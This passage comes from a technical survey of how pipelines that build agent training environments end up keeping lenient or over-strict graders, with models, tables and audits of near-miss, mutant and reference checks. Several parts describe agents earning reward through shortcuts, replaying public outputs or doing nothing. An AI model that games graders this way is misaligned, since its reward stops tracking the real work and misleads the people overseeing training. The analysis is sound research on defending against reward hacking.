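Mistakes in the labels would increase the number of graders needed. If one label in five is wrong in both groups, the observed rates at q = 0.5 move to 58% and 82%, and the experiment needs about 53 graders of each kind instead of 17. Even official benchmark graders are not a safe source of labels. Yin and colleagues had to exclude 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of faults in the original material. Their tests of graders would also be useful here. They rerun each grader to see whether its decision changes, and they remove one of its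 checks at a time to see whether the test submissions reveal the gap.

Researchers could get a preliminary answer from VerifierBench. The 19 models wrote up to 4,218 graders, and the hidden submissions include 907 near-misses. Researchers could simulate a filter that uses a valid submission as the reference in some tasks and a near-miss in others, then compare the graders it keeps with those it drops. They would have to judge leniency using near-misses that didn't serve as references, because otherwise every grader that accepted a flawed reference would count as lenient by definition.

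This simulation would leave out shared mistakes, because the models wrote those graders without seeing the near-misses. Its results would also depend on how closely the near-misses resemble the mistakes models make when writing references. But it would show how often real graders accept plausible but flawed work, a rate that earlier calculations had to assume.

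## Requiring trivial submissions to fail

Besides applying the solvability filter, many pipelines grade a trivial submission and discard the environment if that submission passes. This removes graders that accept anything, but it does not reduce the filter's bias toward partly lenient graders over sound ones.

### What the pipelines test

Write g for the grader, e_ref for the state that the reference solution leaves, and e_0 for the untouched starting state. A pipeline with a two-sided check keeps an environment only if

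g(e_ref) = 1 and g(e_0) = 0

The acceptance rule in *FACET* includes both conditions and also requires the container to build and the reference to run without failing. Gandhi and colleagues have no stored reference, so they use a successful attempt by the solver model instead.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns commits from public code repositories into training tasks. The commit's code change is the reference solution, and its tests are the grader. The tests must pass with the change and fail with an empty solution. According to Poolside, this removes trivial tests and commits whose tests don't exercise the change. For example, if a commit corrects a date calculation but its tests only check file names, the tests also pass on the old code, and the pipeline drops the commit. About 236,000 commits yielded between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks. Filters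 for popular repositories and good code account for part of the reduction, so these numbers don't show how many commits failed the test requirement.

Poolside also penalizes idle agents during training. An agent that stops before making a minimum number of tool calls gets a reward of −0.1, and its work is never tested. If a vacuous grader had passed the filters, an agent therefore couldn't earn the grader's reward by stopping immediately, though it still could by making enough pointless calls first.

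In *CLI-Universe*, the agent that writes the solution gets a hint with the key steps, which the task's instruction leaves out. The tests must fail in the initial environment and pass after this solution has run. According to the paper, this rule removes vacuous tasks, whose tests pass trivially, and solutions that never reach the goal. *CLI-Universe* then describes every surviving example as a transition "from an unsolved state to a verified solution". This is an overstatement, because the check shows only that the grader's verdict changed.

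A third form of the check, used in *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), requires the grader to fail an agent that finishes immediately without taking any action.

The choice of trivial submission can matter. If the vacuous grader for the visitor-counting task also required the JSON file to exist, it would reject the untouched starting state but still accept a file containing an empty dictionary, because its loop would have no entries to check. A pipeline would therefore keep this grader if it graded only the starting state, but discard it if it also submitted a file with an empty dictionary.

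### The 100 graders after both tests

With half of the references correct, the solvability filter leaves 20 sound, 18 partly lenient and 10 vacuous graders from the invented pool of 100. If the trivial submission exposes all the vacuous graders, the two-sided check removes them, and 18 of the 38 remaining graders (47.4%) are partly lenient.

Before any filter, the pool had 20 partly lenient graders to 40 sound ones, or 33.3% of the two kinds together. The rise from 33.3% to 47.4% comes entirely from flawed references, and it is larger when fewer references are correct:

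| q | Sound survivors | Partly lenient survivors | Partly lenient share | Lenient share with the solvability filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 19.6 | 35.3% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 47.4% | 58.3% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16.4 | 80.4% | 86.8% |

The extra test removes 10 lenient graders in every row and no sound ones. On easy tasks, this is close to the best a developer could hope for, since the share of lenient graders ends up only two percentage points higher than before filtering. On hard tasks, four in five of the remaining graders are still lenient.

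At q = 0.5, the check also reduces the number of survivors with a wrong reference from 13 to 8, and all 8 have partly lenient graders.

### Why the odds do not change

The table follows from a short proof. Sound and partly lenient graders both reject the trivial submission, by definition. The probability of passing both tests is therefore the probability of passing the reference test, multiplied by 1:

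P(keep | sound) = q × 1

P(keep | partly lenient) = [q + (1 − q)f] × 1

Their ratio is still 1 + f(1 − q)/q, the factor by which the solvability filter alone raises the odds of a partly lenient grader. Requiring more trivial submissions to fail would not change it either, because partly lenient graders reject those too. The odds would change only if the test included a submission that the two kinds of grader treat differently.

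Counting graders also shows the limit. The first comparison of graders for the visitor-counting task used five submissions: no file, two wrong files and two correct ones. A grader passes or fails each, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible sets of verdicts. The two-sided check fixes two of the verdicts, which leaves 8 sets. If the reference is the correct file with the oldest day first, only one of the 8 is sound. If the reference is the file with unconverted times, none is sound, because all 8 accept a wrong file. Models don't write these eight graders equally often, so one in eight is not an estimate of the share of graders passing the check that are sound.

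The partly lenient grader from that example gets through with a wrong reference, one that forgets to convert the times and reports two visitors on each day:

1. The pipeline grades the untouched starting state. There is no file, so the grader fails it, as required.
2. The pipeline runs the reference and grades the result. The file exists, the dates are right and both values are whole numbers, so the grader passes it, as required.

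The environment enters the training pool with a grader that never looks at the counts.

The check also misses mistakes that the reference and the grader share. In the earlier example of 100 environments whose graders all compare the counts exactly, 24 had the same time-zone mistake in both the reference and the grader. All 24 graders reject a missing file, so the two-sided check keeps those environments.

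A real grader shows the same gap. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) run each grader before the agent starts, to ensure that no task passes without any action, and again after the agent finishes. One task asked for a single problem record in ServiceNow, an IT support system for companies. The agent created two, and the grader passed the run because it only checked whether a matching record existed. Bechard and colleagues found such duplicates in only 2 of 200 runs by their terminal agent on tasks of this kind, so the gap seldom mattered there.

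The order in which some pipelines write a task's parts makes the check easier to satisfy. In *FACET*, the model writes the grader last, after observing both the starting state and the state that the reference leaves. The acceptance rule then tests the grader on the same two states, so a grader can pass by checking for any difference between them, even the existence of a new file. The graders in *FACET* average about 23 tests per task, so most probably check much more than that, but the rule doesn't require it.

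*CLI-Universe* has another filter, meant to remove easy tasks, that can also change the odds. A separate agent attempts each task without the hint, and the pipeline keeps the task only if this attempt fails and the hinted one succeeds. If the attempt without the hint is flawed, a sound grader always fails it, but a partly lenient one fails it with probability 1 − f. This requirement therefore multiplies the odds of a partly lenient grader by 1 − f, which is 0.2 when f = 0.8. At q = 0.5, the combined factor is 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so the filters together favour sound graders. At q = 0.1, the combined factor is 1.64, which still favours partly lenient graders but is well below the 8.2 of the two-sided check alone.

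This calculation assumes that the agent without the hint makes the same kinds of mistakes as the writer of the reference, but independently. If the agent gives up without writing a file, both kinds of grader fail it and the odds don't change. The filter also discards sound graders whenever the agent solves the task without help. Still, the example suggests that a plausible failed attempt is much more informative than an untouched starting state. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) goes further and requires the grader to also fail the state left when a key step is missing.

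### What a reviewer found after the check

The proof shows that partly lenient graders survive, but not how many of them real pipelines produce. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence. They built ProbeAgent, which generates new test environments from 14 existing benchmark tasks to discover why agents fail. These environments have the same parts as training environments, although they are used for diagnosis.

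A candidate must pass three gates. The execution gate requires the reference to succeed and a run with no action to fail. A static check then looks for assertions in the grader that are hidden or depend on something external. Finally, a reviewer reads the instruction and the implementation and looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. The reviewer can't run commands or repair anything. If it rejects the candidate, the builder tries again, for up to five rounds or 30 minutes.

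Over 1,451 build rounds, the gates rejected the following:

| Gate | Rounds rejected |
|---|---|
| Execution (reference passes, no action fails) | 349 |
| Static check of the grader's source | 0 |
| Reviewer | 638 |

The gates run in sequence, so the reviewer saw only the 1,102 rounds that passed the execution gate, and rejected 58% of them. Huang and colleagues give one total for both halves of the execution gate, so it is unclear how many of the 349 had a vacuous grader and how many had a failing reference.

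The reviewer could record several findings for the same round. The most frequent were:

| Finding | Rounds | Share of the 1,102 |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns the reward without the intended work | 565 | 51% |
| The grader does not check the requested outcome | 323 | 29% |
| The grader imposes an unstated requirement | 255 | 23% |
| The instruction omits a rule needed to solve the task | 220 | 20% |

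Accepting shortcuts and leaving outcomes unchecked are both forms of leniency, and all of these graders had already rejected a run that took no action. Huang and colleagues explain that the execution gate never tests the grader on these shortcuts because neither the reference run nor the idle run attempts them.

The 255 rounds with unstated requirements have the opposite defect, in that their graders are too strict. These graders still pass the two-sided check because the reference solution happens to satisfy the extra requirement. The builder wrote both the solution and the grader, so both may follow conventions that the task doesn't state, as in SETA's archiving task.

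An environment can pass even when its task has drifted from the original. In one case, the builder started from a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines and produced an unrelated code-editing task. With a matching grader and reference, that task could have passed the execution gate. The pipeline needs a separate check that the new task preserves the original question.

The reviewer that produced these counts is a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run with the same settings as the builder but in a separate session. It may miss mistakes that the builder also tends to make, which would make the counts too low. It may also report faults that aren't there, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often its findings are right. The two audits of TMax showed how much such labels can depend on the judge. The figures also count rounds, not environments, so a candidate that failed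 review four times appears four times.

The findings also don't measure the bias itself. Without a count of lenient graders before the execution gate, nobody can tell whether their share rose. A shortcut has little effect on f if the writer of a reference would never take it. The 323 unchecked outcomes are closer to what the formula describes, because an honest mistake in an unchecked outcome will pass.

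A manual audit of 20 randomly chosen environments found six with a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format, such as a grader that required a key order the instruction never mentioned. One of the six had a wrong value. The sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. The audit covered wrong answers and excessive strictness, so it doesn't show how many shortcuts remained.

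Huang and colleagues also reran the references in nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine passed. This confirms that a submission can pass these graders, but not that an agent could have known what they required.

### When the check is enough

The test is still worth running, and it should come before a model reviews each environment. Grading the untouched starting state takes one fresh container and one run of the grader, with no model calls unless the grader uses a model. The reviewer in ProbeAgent reads every environment, which takes a model session each time.

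Requiring trivial submissions to fail also makes the solvability filter safer to use. On its own, the filter lowers the share of sound graders in the invented pool if fewer than 46% of the references are correct. The two-sided check reduces that threshold to 29%. At q = 0.5, 52.6% of the survivors are sound, compared with 41.7% after the solvability filter alone.

Vacuous graders are the worst kind for a pipeline that trains models to imitate successful runs, as *CLI-Universe* and *FACET* do, because they label every run a success, even those that did none of the work. They may do less direct harm in group-relative reinforcement learning, where attempts have zero advantage if every attempt in their group passes.

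If references are nearly always right, the two-sided check leaves little bias to correct. In the invented pool, the partly lenient share stays within one point of its original 33.3% as long as at least 95% of references are correct. Poolside may be near this case, since its references are code changes that developers committed. But even with perfect references, the check neither raises nor lowers the original 33.3%. If the model that writes the graders produces many partly lenient ones, a developer still has to find them some other way.

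Repair can also cancel the gain. *FACET* sends failed candidates back for up to five repairs, and a model can make a vacuous grader reject the starting state by adding one line that requires the output file to exist. The new grader still accepts any file. Suppose this happens to all 10 vacuous graders in the invented pool at q = 0.5, and nothing else gets repaired. All 10 survive, and lenient graders make up 28 of 48 survivors, or 58.3%, the same share as without the trivial-submission test. Discarding the environment, or asking for a grader that checks the actual result, avoids this.

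### When doing nothing is right

The untouched starting state is a correct result for some tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers under a company's rules. A customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. If the ticket is non-refundable, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, and on some tasks also checks the agent's replies for required text. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks.

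*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure for the retail tasks, with 5 of 115 accepting an empty run. The same grader gave a passing run a score of zero after the researchers corrupted one of its database writes. It checks database changes strictly, but it can't distinguish an agent that considered the request and refused from one that never read it.

A two-sided check would discard all of these tasks. Some should be discarded, because their graders reward an agent for ignoring the customer. But discarding them all also leaves the agent few chances to learn when to refuse. The remaining tasks all require some action, so an agent that grants every request may never lose reward for it.

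One solution is to grade something that an idle agent doesn't produce. Bechard and colleagues do this for tasks that only ask for information. Their grader extracts the answer from the agent's final message, so an agent that says nothing fails. For the flight task, the grader could require a refusal that gives the fare rule as the reason. This kind of check is weak when the required text is too simple. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* notes that if the text is something like "4", agents can pass with random replies or by returning all the data.

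Many tasks require an agent to change some things and leave others alone. For these tasks, the check works better on individual assertions than on the grader as a whole. Shen and colleagues require every test to fail on the untouched environment, which rules out a useful test that the original log is still intact. *LegoEnv* instead requires only assertions about what the agent must write to fail at the start. Assertions about what it must leave untouched have to hold at the start, and some possible state of the environment must violate them. A grader for paying approved invoices can then include a test that the unapproved ones remain unpaid, and still reject an agent that does nothing.

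When the correct solution to a task is not to act, a pipeline can pair it with a task that requires action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) builds a benchmark from such pairs, which share their tools and differ in one controlled respect. An agent that always acts or always refuses passes only one task in each pair. A training pipeline could adapt the two-sided check in the same way. For the non-refundable ticket, the grader would have to pass a proper refusal and fail a run that issues the refund, which is the correct solution to the paired task with a refundable ticket.

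## Stronger negative tests and independent references

Partly lenient graders survive the two-sided check because they reject trivial submissions and accept some flawed references. A pipeline can make the negative test harder by discarding any grader that passes a nearly correct but wrong submission. It can also get more reliable references, so that leniency does less to help a grader survive.

### How many near-misses it takes

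Let h be the probability that a partly lenient grader accepts a near-miss. The grader survives m near-misses only if it rejects all of them. If its verdicts are independent, the solvability filter and the near-misses together multiply the odds of a partly lenient grader against a sound one by

[1 + f(1 − q)/q] × (1 − h)^m

In the invented pool of 100 graders, with q = 0.5 and f = 0.8, the two-sided check leaves 20 sound graders and 18 partly lenient ones. Near-misses remove none of the sound ones, so the partly lenient share falls:

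| Near-misses | Partly lenient share, h = 0.8 | Partly lenient share, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 15.3% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 22.8% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 8.8% |

Two near-misses are almost enough if they contain the same mistakes as the flawed references, because h then equals f. If their mistakes are cruder and lenient graders usually catch them, h is lower, and even ten near-misses leave some lenient graders in the pool. One near-miss with h = 0.8 removes more lenient graders than five with h = 0.2, so choosing realistic mistakes is a better first step than adding more near-misses.

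Hard tasks need more near-misses. At q = 0.1, the two-sided check leaves 4 sound and 16.4 partly lenient graders. With h = 0.2, it takes 17 near-misses to bring the partly lenient share below 10%, compared with 10 at q = 0.5. The pool still has only 4 sound graders, because adding near-misses can't restore the 36 that the filter removed when their references were flawed.

### Repeated mistakes and wrong labels

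Near-misses filter out fewer partly lenient graders if they resemble each other. Suppose half of these graders accept 40% of the near-misses and the other half accept none, because the near-misses don't test their gaps. The average h is still 0.2, but the partly lenient share is 32.7% instead of 22.8% after five near-misses, and 31.2% instead of 8.8% after ten. The share stays above 31% however many near-misses the pipeline adds.

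In the visitor-counting task, such a grader might check only that the two counts add up to three. It would reject the file with unconverted times and the file that counts requests, since the counts in each add up to four. It would still accept the wrong answer of two visitors on 1 March and one on 2 March, which an agent could get by sorting the counts separately from the dates. Testing more variations of the first two mistakes would not expose this gap.

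The labels can also be wrong. Pipelines often produce near-misses by mutation, which introduces one fault into the reference solution. The mutant is wrong if the reference is correct and the fault matters, but a mutant of a flawed reference may be correct. Suppose the reference for the visitor-counting task does not convert the times and reports two visitors on each day. A mutation that adds five hours to every timestamp repairs it, but the pipeline labels the repaired file as wrong. The grader that expects local-date counts accepts the flawed reference and rejects the correct file, so it passes the mutation test.

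Another mutation of the same reference might count requests instead of visitors. On this log, it would also produce counts of two and two, so its output file would be identical to the reference's. No grader can accept one and reject the other, so the pipeline would discard every grader.

Mutants of a correct reference can be mislabelled too. If a mutation lists the newest day first, the file is still correct because the instruction doesn't specify an order. A filter that requires graders to reject this file would remove the sound grader and could keep one that accepts only the reference's order.

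### Audits with mutants and defective work

La, Jo and colleagues (2026) used mutants to check graders in *GameEngineBench*, a set of 110 programming tasks in the Unreal game engine. For each task, they removed a feature from an existing game, described it for agents to implement, and derived the reference from the original code. They made 567 mutants with one fault each for 72 of the tasks, and reviewers excluded any whose fault made no difference. The graders rejected 550 of the mutants, or 97%.

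This rate is an upper limit, because La and colleagues had used the same mutants to find and fix weak tests. Of the 17 mutants that survived, 13 were in code that the tests ran, but no test checked anything the fault changed. In one, a timer that should repeatedly create computer-controlled players fired only once. The test checked that the timer was active at the start of the match but did not wait for a second wave of players.

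The mistakes in mutants may also differ from those agents make. The full graders rejected 926 of 1,210 agent submissions. Without the tests that play a whole game session, they would have passed 209 of those 926 (23%). They would also have missed 193 (35%) of the 550 mutants that the full graders caught. Agents' failures were therefore easier to catch, perhaps because a failed attempt often contains several mistakes and a mutant contains only one.

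*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders for tasks in engineering software, such as designing a part or simulating its behaviour under load. All 96 sampled references passed after review and repair. The graders also accepted all 85 alternative solutions and rejected all 42 defective submissions.

The alternatives are a useful test for over-strict graders. Eighty come from tasks where the agent may choose between two simulation programs, and five are different designs for a lightweight part. The defective submissions are a much weaker test for lenient graders, because half are empty and the other half report results without the files that should contain them. Even a partly lenient grader rejects most such work, so the 42 rejections reveal little about how the graders would treat a complete but slightly wrong design. The labels are more reliable than usual, since the task authors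 assigned them before running the grader and a second person reviewed them without using its output.

The most informative of these audits, from *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks based on scientific software. Li, Shi and colleagues run an existing program on various inputs and show the agent some of the results. The agent must write a program that produces the same results on hidden inputs. The grader compares the two programs' outputs, with tolerances for numbers and special rules for shapes.

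Li and colleagues adjusted the graders until they rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs in a development set. They then froze the graders and tested them on 1,200 new outputs from 100 tasks. The invalid outputs in this new set contained realistic faults, such as wrong units, fields that contradicted each other or values taken from a different input.

| Audit | Invalid submissions | Accepted | Valid alternatives | Rejected |
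|---|---|---|---|---|
| La and colleagues | 567 | 17 | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 42 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues (scientific software) | 800 | 3 | 400 | 6 |

Two of the three false acceptances were circuit values that differed from the reference by one unit and fell within the tolerance. The third was a slightly sheared shape. All six false rejections were surfaces that described the same object with a different mesh of triangles. Only 24 of the 400 valid outputs were shapes, so the false rejection rate was 1.5% overall but 25% for shapes.

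The labels limit the precision of these rates. Two people judged 200 of the outputs without seeing the labels, and their final judgments contradicted four of the labels. They judged two of the 100 outputs labelled invalid to be correct. The graders accepted 0.4% of invalid outputs according to the original labels, but 2 in 100 according to human judgment.

When it builds tasks, the pipeline also uses a negative test that requires the grader to fail three programs that only replay outputs from the public examples. For the visitor-counting task, such a program would return the counts from an example log whatever log it received. When Li and colleagues left out this requirement, the pipeline kept 3,252 tasks instead of 3,000, and replaying solved 6.8% of them. In one large run, agents submitted 75 programs that replayed public outputs and 1,591 that gave the same output for different hidden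 inputs.

### Ten implementations instead of one

People had reviewed or calibrated the graders in these audits. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests graders as models write them. For each of 300 programming tasks, an agent reads the requirements and writes tests without seeing the solutions used to evaluate those tests. The researchers then run the tests on the starting program and ten implementations: the reference, four other correct ones and five incorrect ones.

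The incorrect implementations are failed attempts by coding agents, so they contain mistakes that agents really make. To limit repetition, incorrect implementations of the same task must fail different checks in the original benchmark or differ in code structure. The labels also come from the original benchmark's tests, which two experts first reviewed for gaps and excessive strictness.

If only the starting program and the reference are used, the experiment becomes a two-sided check. Test suites written by the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed this check on 59.67% of tasks but classified all ten implementations correctly on only 28.00%. So 95 of the 179 suites that passed the two-sided check, or 53%, misclassified at least one of the other nine implementations. Flawed references can't explain these errors, because the references had passed separate validation.

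Two of the suites that passed are clear examples of partly lenient graders. One tests a program that compares poker hands but never compares a straight starting with an ace against three of a kind, so it accepts a program that misjudges this case. The other tests a program that separates groups of brackets. Its inputs include unmatched brackets, but it checks only the number of groups in the output and accepts a program that throws away valid groups.

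Li and colleagues also varied the number of implementations on 50 of the tasks, using tests written by six models. The tests succeeded 49.3% of the time with the reference alone. Adding five incorrect implementations lowered this to 30.5%, and adding two more lowered it to 29.3%. These figures fit the near-miss formula if 58% of the suites that accept the reference catch every incorrect implementation and the rest catch each one with probability 0.38. The fit doesn't confirm the formula, which has three unknowns and was fitted to only three figures. Similar mistakes among the later implementations could also explain the small second drop. If h is about 0.38, though, five near-misses would lower the partly lenient share in the invented pool from 47.4% to 7.6%.

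### References from people and existing software

Better references reduce the bias at its source. Human code changes usually pass the project's own tests and a reviewer before they become tasks, so q is probably high. La and colleagues rely on this when they derive references from working games, although they had to edit one reference during testing.

For the tasks based on scientific software, q is close to 1 by definition. The agent has to reproduce the program's behaviour, so the program's output counts as correct even if the program contains a scientific error. Two people spent a total of about 336 hours manually preparing 500 programs, or about 40 minutes per program. Each program yielded six tasks, so the average was under seven minutes per task.

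These sources cover only work that somebody has already done and published as code. They also don't improve the graders that a model writes.

### Writing the specification first

A pipeline can also change the order in which it writes the parts of a task, so that the grader and the reference are not fitted to each other. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts with a blueprint that specifies which information leads to the answer, what the environment must contain and what the grader must check. A model then builds the environment. The pipeline computes the answer by running the blueprint's steps on the finished data, rather than using a value the model proposed earlier. It also checks for other equally defensible answers.

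One of their tasks is to determine whether a manufacturer's metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are delivering on time this quarter. The computed answer is that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, were on time, which is below the required 90%. The blueprint also includes decoys, such as an 85% threshold for a different measure and eight deliveries from a supplier region that has since changed.

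Each decoy leads to a predictable mistake, so it also shows which near-misses the grader must reject. An agent that uses the 85% threshold instead of 90% still concludes correctly that the suppliers miss the target, because 81.25% is below both. A grader that checked only the conclusion would accept this mistake, but the generated grader also requires the 90% figure.

The grader allows the delivery rate to be off by one percentage point. If six or seven of the eight decoy deliveries were on time, an agent that wrongly included them would report 80.8% or 81.7% and stay within this margin. The generated grader therefore needs its separate check that the agent excluded them.

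This order prevents the tests from copying the reference's output, but it doesn't make the reference and the grader independent. Both come from the blueprint, so a misreading in the blueprint can end up in both, like any error in privileged ground truth. Noronha and colleagues had people check every task they kept, including whether the grader matched the intended meaning. In an easier configuration, 84.9% of candidates remained after three rounds of repair, compared with 80.0% in a harder one.

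Repair also made the harder configuration much easier. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low average score on about 200 of 350 candidates before repair, and on about 109 of the remaining 280 afterwards. Faults in the environments, answers or graders had evidently caused much of the apparent difficulty.

### Using several references

A pipeline that asks several models for a reference makes the bias worse if it requires the grader to accept two independent references. At q = 0.5, a sound grader accepts both with probability 0.25 and a partly lenient one with probability 0.81, so the partly lenient share rises from 47.4% to 61.8%.

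Comparing the references with each other works better. Suppose the pipeline keeps an environment only if both references produce the same result and the grader accepts it. Assume ten equally common mistakes, each with a different result. Both references are correct 25% of the time and make the same mistake 2.5% of the time, so 91% of the pairs that agree are correct. Partly lenient graders then make up 35.1% of those kept. Both methods keep 10 sound graders, but the comparison keeps 5.4 partly lenient ones instead of 16.2.

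The benefit of comparing references depends on how often they make the same mistake. If flawed references always do, comparing them leaves the share at 47.4%, and the pipeline loses half of its sound graders. Comparison is also harder when a task has many correct results, since two good solutions may give different ones.

TestHelix, a method that Li and colleagues present with *TestPrism*, checks tests by running them on extra solutions. Several agents each write a test suite and a solution to the task. Each suite must fail on the starting program and pass on the same agent's solution. TestHelix then runs each suite on the other agents' solutions. A reviewer also compares the tests with the requirements, and the method sends errors back for correction.

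| Method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One suite and solution | 20.33% | 21.67% |
| Three pairs, one suite chosen at random | 21.00% | 22.67% |
| Three pairs with cross-checking | 27.67% | 29.00% |
| Five pairs with cross-checking | 28.33% | 29.67% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks on which the final tests judged all ten implementations correctly. Producing more pairs adds at most one percentage point, while checking them against each other adds more than six. Since cross-checking includes the reviewer and the corrections, the experiment doesn't show how much the extra solutions contribute on their own.

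Cross-checking improved GPT-5.6 Sol's tests by making them less strict. They accepted 64% of the correct alternatives, up from 58%, but rejected 85% of the incorrect ones, down from 87%. Kimi K3's tests improved on both measures. Another agent's solution may expose an unstated requirement more easily than a missing check, because a correct solution that fails is more noticeable than a flawed one that passes.

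### Selecting by differences between solvers

Some filters can remove lenient graders without anyone labelling near-misses. They use the fact that a lenient grader lets too many attempts pass.

CalibForge keeps a task if a stronger model passes and a weaker one fails. If the weaker model's attempt is flawed, it acts as a near-miss. Another version has three models attempt the task and keeps it if at least one passes and at least one fails. Suppose, in the two-model version, that the stronger model is correct with probability q and the two models make the same kinds of mistakes independently. Filtering then multiplies the odds that a grader is partly lenient by 0.36 at q = 0.5 and by 1.64 at q = 0.1, the same factors as for *CLI-Universe*'s hinted and unhinted attempts. The three-model version also gives these factors if its models are equally capable.

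Repetition weakens this selection. Meng and colleagues allow up to 50 rounds of revision and new attempts. If each solver is correct half the time, a task with a sound grader produces the required result in 25% of rounds, and one with a partly lenient grader in 9%. Over 20 rounds, even if the revisions changed nothing, 99.7% of tasks with sound graders and 84.8% of those with partly lenient graders would produce it at least once, raising the odds factor from 0.36 to 0.85. Revision may counteract this, because the agent that wrote the task looks for shortcuts when both solvers pass. But it may only make the task harder without fixing the grader.

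*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a ceiling on the pass rate. Its pipeline first requires a reference to pass, with repair if it fails. It then creates four versions of the task with increasing amounts of data, and a separate agent audits the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempts each version eight times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if the pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 on all four versions, which means one to six passes on each. The final collection has 215 tasks.

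For a single version, the chance of staying within these limits depends on both the solver and the grader:

| Solver is correct | Grader | Expected pass rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | Sound | 95% | 5.7% |
| 90% | Sound | 90% | 18.7% |
| 50% | Sound | 50% | 96.1% |
| 50% | Partly lenient (f = 0.8) | 90% | 18.7% |
| 5% | Sound | 5% | 33.7% |
| 5% | Partly lenient (f = 0.8) | 81% | 46.7% |

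On tasks of medium difficulty, the ceiling removes about four in five of the partly lenient graders and almost none of the sound ones. On easy tasks, it removes sound graders at the same rate as partly lenient ones, because a 90% pass rate can come from either a correct solver or a lenient grader. This discards some useful training data, since at a 90% pass rate, at least one of eight attempts fails 57% of the time, which is enough to produce a learning signal.

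The filter still favors lenient graders on very hard tasks. If the solver is correct 5% of the time, a sound grader often fails all eight attempts, and the requirement of at least one pass removes it. A partly lenient grader is 1.4 times as likely to survive as a sound one. If the four versions gave independent results with the same probabilities, it would be 3.7 times as likely to survive all four. The ceiling also misses graders that are only slightly lenient, because they don't raise the pass rate enough to exceed it.

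The scoring rule that Du and colleagues found with EvoSyn rates each test by the gap in quality between the solutions that pass it and those that fail it. The pipeline then discards a problem if its tests produce no ranking. This removes vacuous tests, but also problems so easy that every solution passes.

A test can separate solutions and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes five tests for the visitor-counting task. Two don't check the counts, two require local-date counts and one requires the correct UTC counts. A solution that omits the UTC conversion passes four tests and has a quality of 0.8, while a correct solution passes three and has a quality of 0.6. The two wrong tests each score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the correct test scores −0.2. The rule therefore gives higher scores to tests that use the more common interpretation. Du and colleagues select the scoring rule by comparing its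 choices with human-written tests on a small set of problems, but this doesn't correct tests for new problems.

### Checking that correct alternatives pass

Every negative test favours over-strict graders, because a grader that rejects nearly everything will also reject the near-misses. Near-misses that are actually correct make this worse, because a sound grader will accept them and fail the test. If 2 in 100 are correct, as the human judges found in the scientific-software audit, a test with ten near-misses would remove 18% of the sound graders, and one with fifty would remove 64%. A grader that accepts only the reference's exact output would pass both tests.

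*TestPrism* shows that a high rejection rate can be misleading. Among the best versions of six model families, GLM 5.3's tests rejected the most incorrect implementations (86.33%). But they accepted only 50.33% of the correct alternatives and judged all ten implementations correctly on just 11.33% of tasks, the lowest share of the six. Qwen3.8 Max's tests rejected only 66.00% of the incorrect implementations, but they accepted 77.00% of the correct alternatives and judged all ten implementations correctly on 23.67% of tasks.

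Pipelines should therefore also run correct solutions that differ from the reference. If over-strict graders each accept half of such solutions, running three will remove seven in eight of these graders. For the visitor-counting task, a file that lists the oldest day first would expose the grader that requires the newest day first.

This works only if the alternatives are correct. A flawed alternative biases the filter toward lenient graders, just as a flawed reference does. If only half of the alternatives are correct, each one multiplies the odds of a partly lenient grader by another 1.8. Alternatives therefore need the same independent check as near-misses, which is likely to take a lot of work on hard tasks.

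### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Defect it removes | Defect it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses must fail | Partly lenient graders that accept one of them | Gaps that no near-miss tests, and over-strict graders | One grader run per near-miss, and checking the labels |
| Correct alternatives must pass | Over-strict graders | Lenient graders | Different correct solutions for each task |
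| References from people or existing software | Most flawed references | Lenient graders that the model writes anyway | Limited to existing work; 40 minutes per program in the scientific collection |
| Specification before task and grader | Copying between reference and grader | Errors in the specification | Human review of every task in AutoGym |
| Comparing several references | Flawed references with different mistakes | Shared mistakes | Several solutions per task, and good tasks lost when references disagree |
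| Stronger solver passes, weaker one fails | Very lenient graders | Lenient graders on hard tasks | Two attempts per round, for up to 50 rounds |
| Ceiling on the pass rate | Very lenient graders | Slightly lenient graders, and lenient ones on hard tasks | 32 attempts per task in ProgAgent, and the loss of easy sound tasks |
| Scoring tests by how well they separate solutions | Tests that all solutions pass | Mistakes that most tests share | 256 runs per problem for 16 solutions and 16 tests |

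Near-misses and better references complement each other because they change different parts of the formula. In the invented pool, better references that raise q from 0.5 to 0.95 lower the partly lenient share from 47.4% to 34.3%. Five near-misses with h = 0.2 alone lower it to 22.8%, and the two remedies together lower it to 14.6%. Better references also raise the number of surviving sound graders from 20 to 38, so the developer needs about half as many candidates to get the same number of sound environments.

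## What lenient graders do to trained agents

In reinforcement learning, a false acceptance rewards the mistake that the grader missed. The harm depends on whether the agent can repeat the mistake and keep earning the reward.

### How a mistake earns a reward

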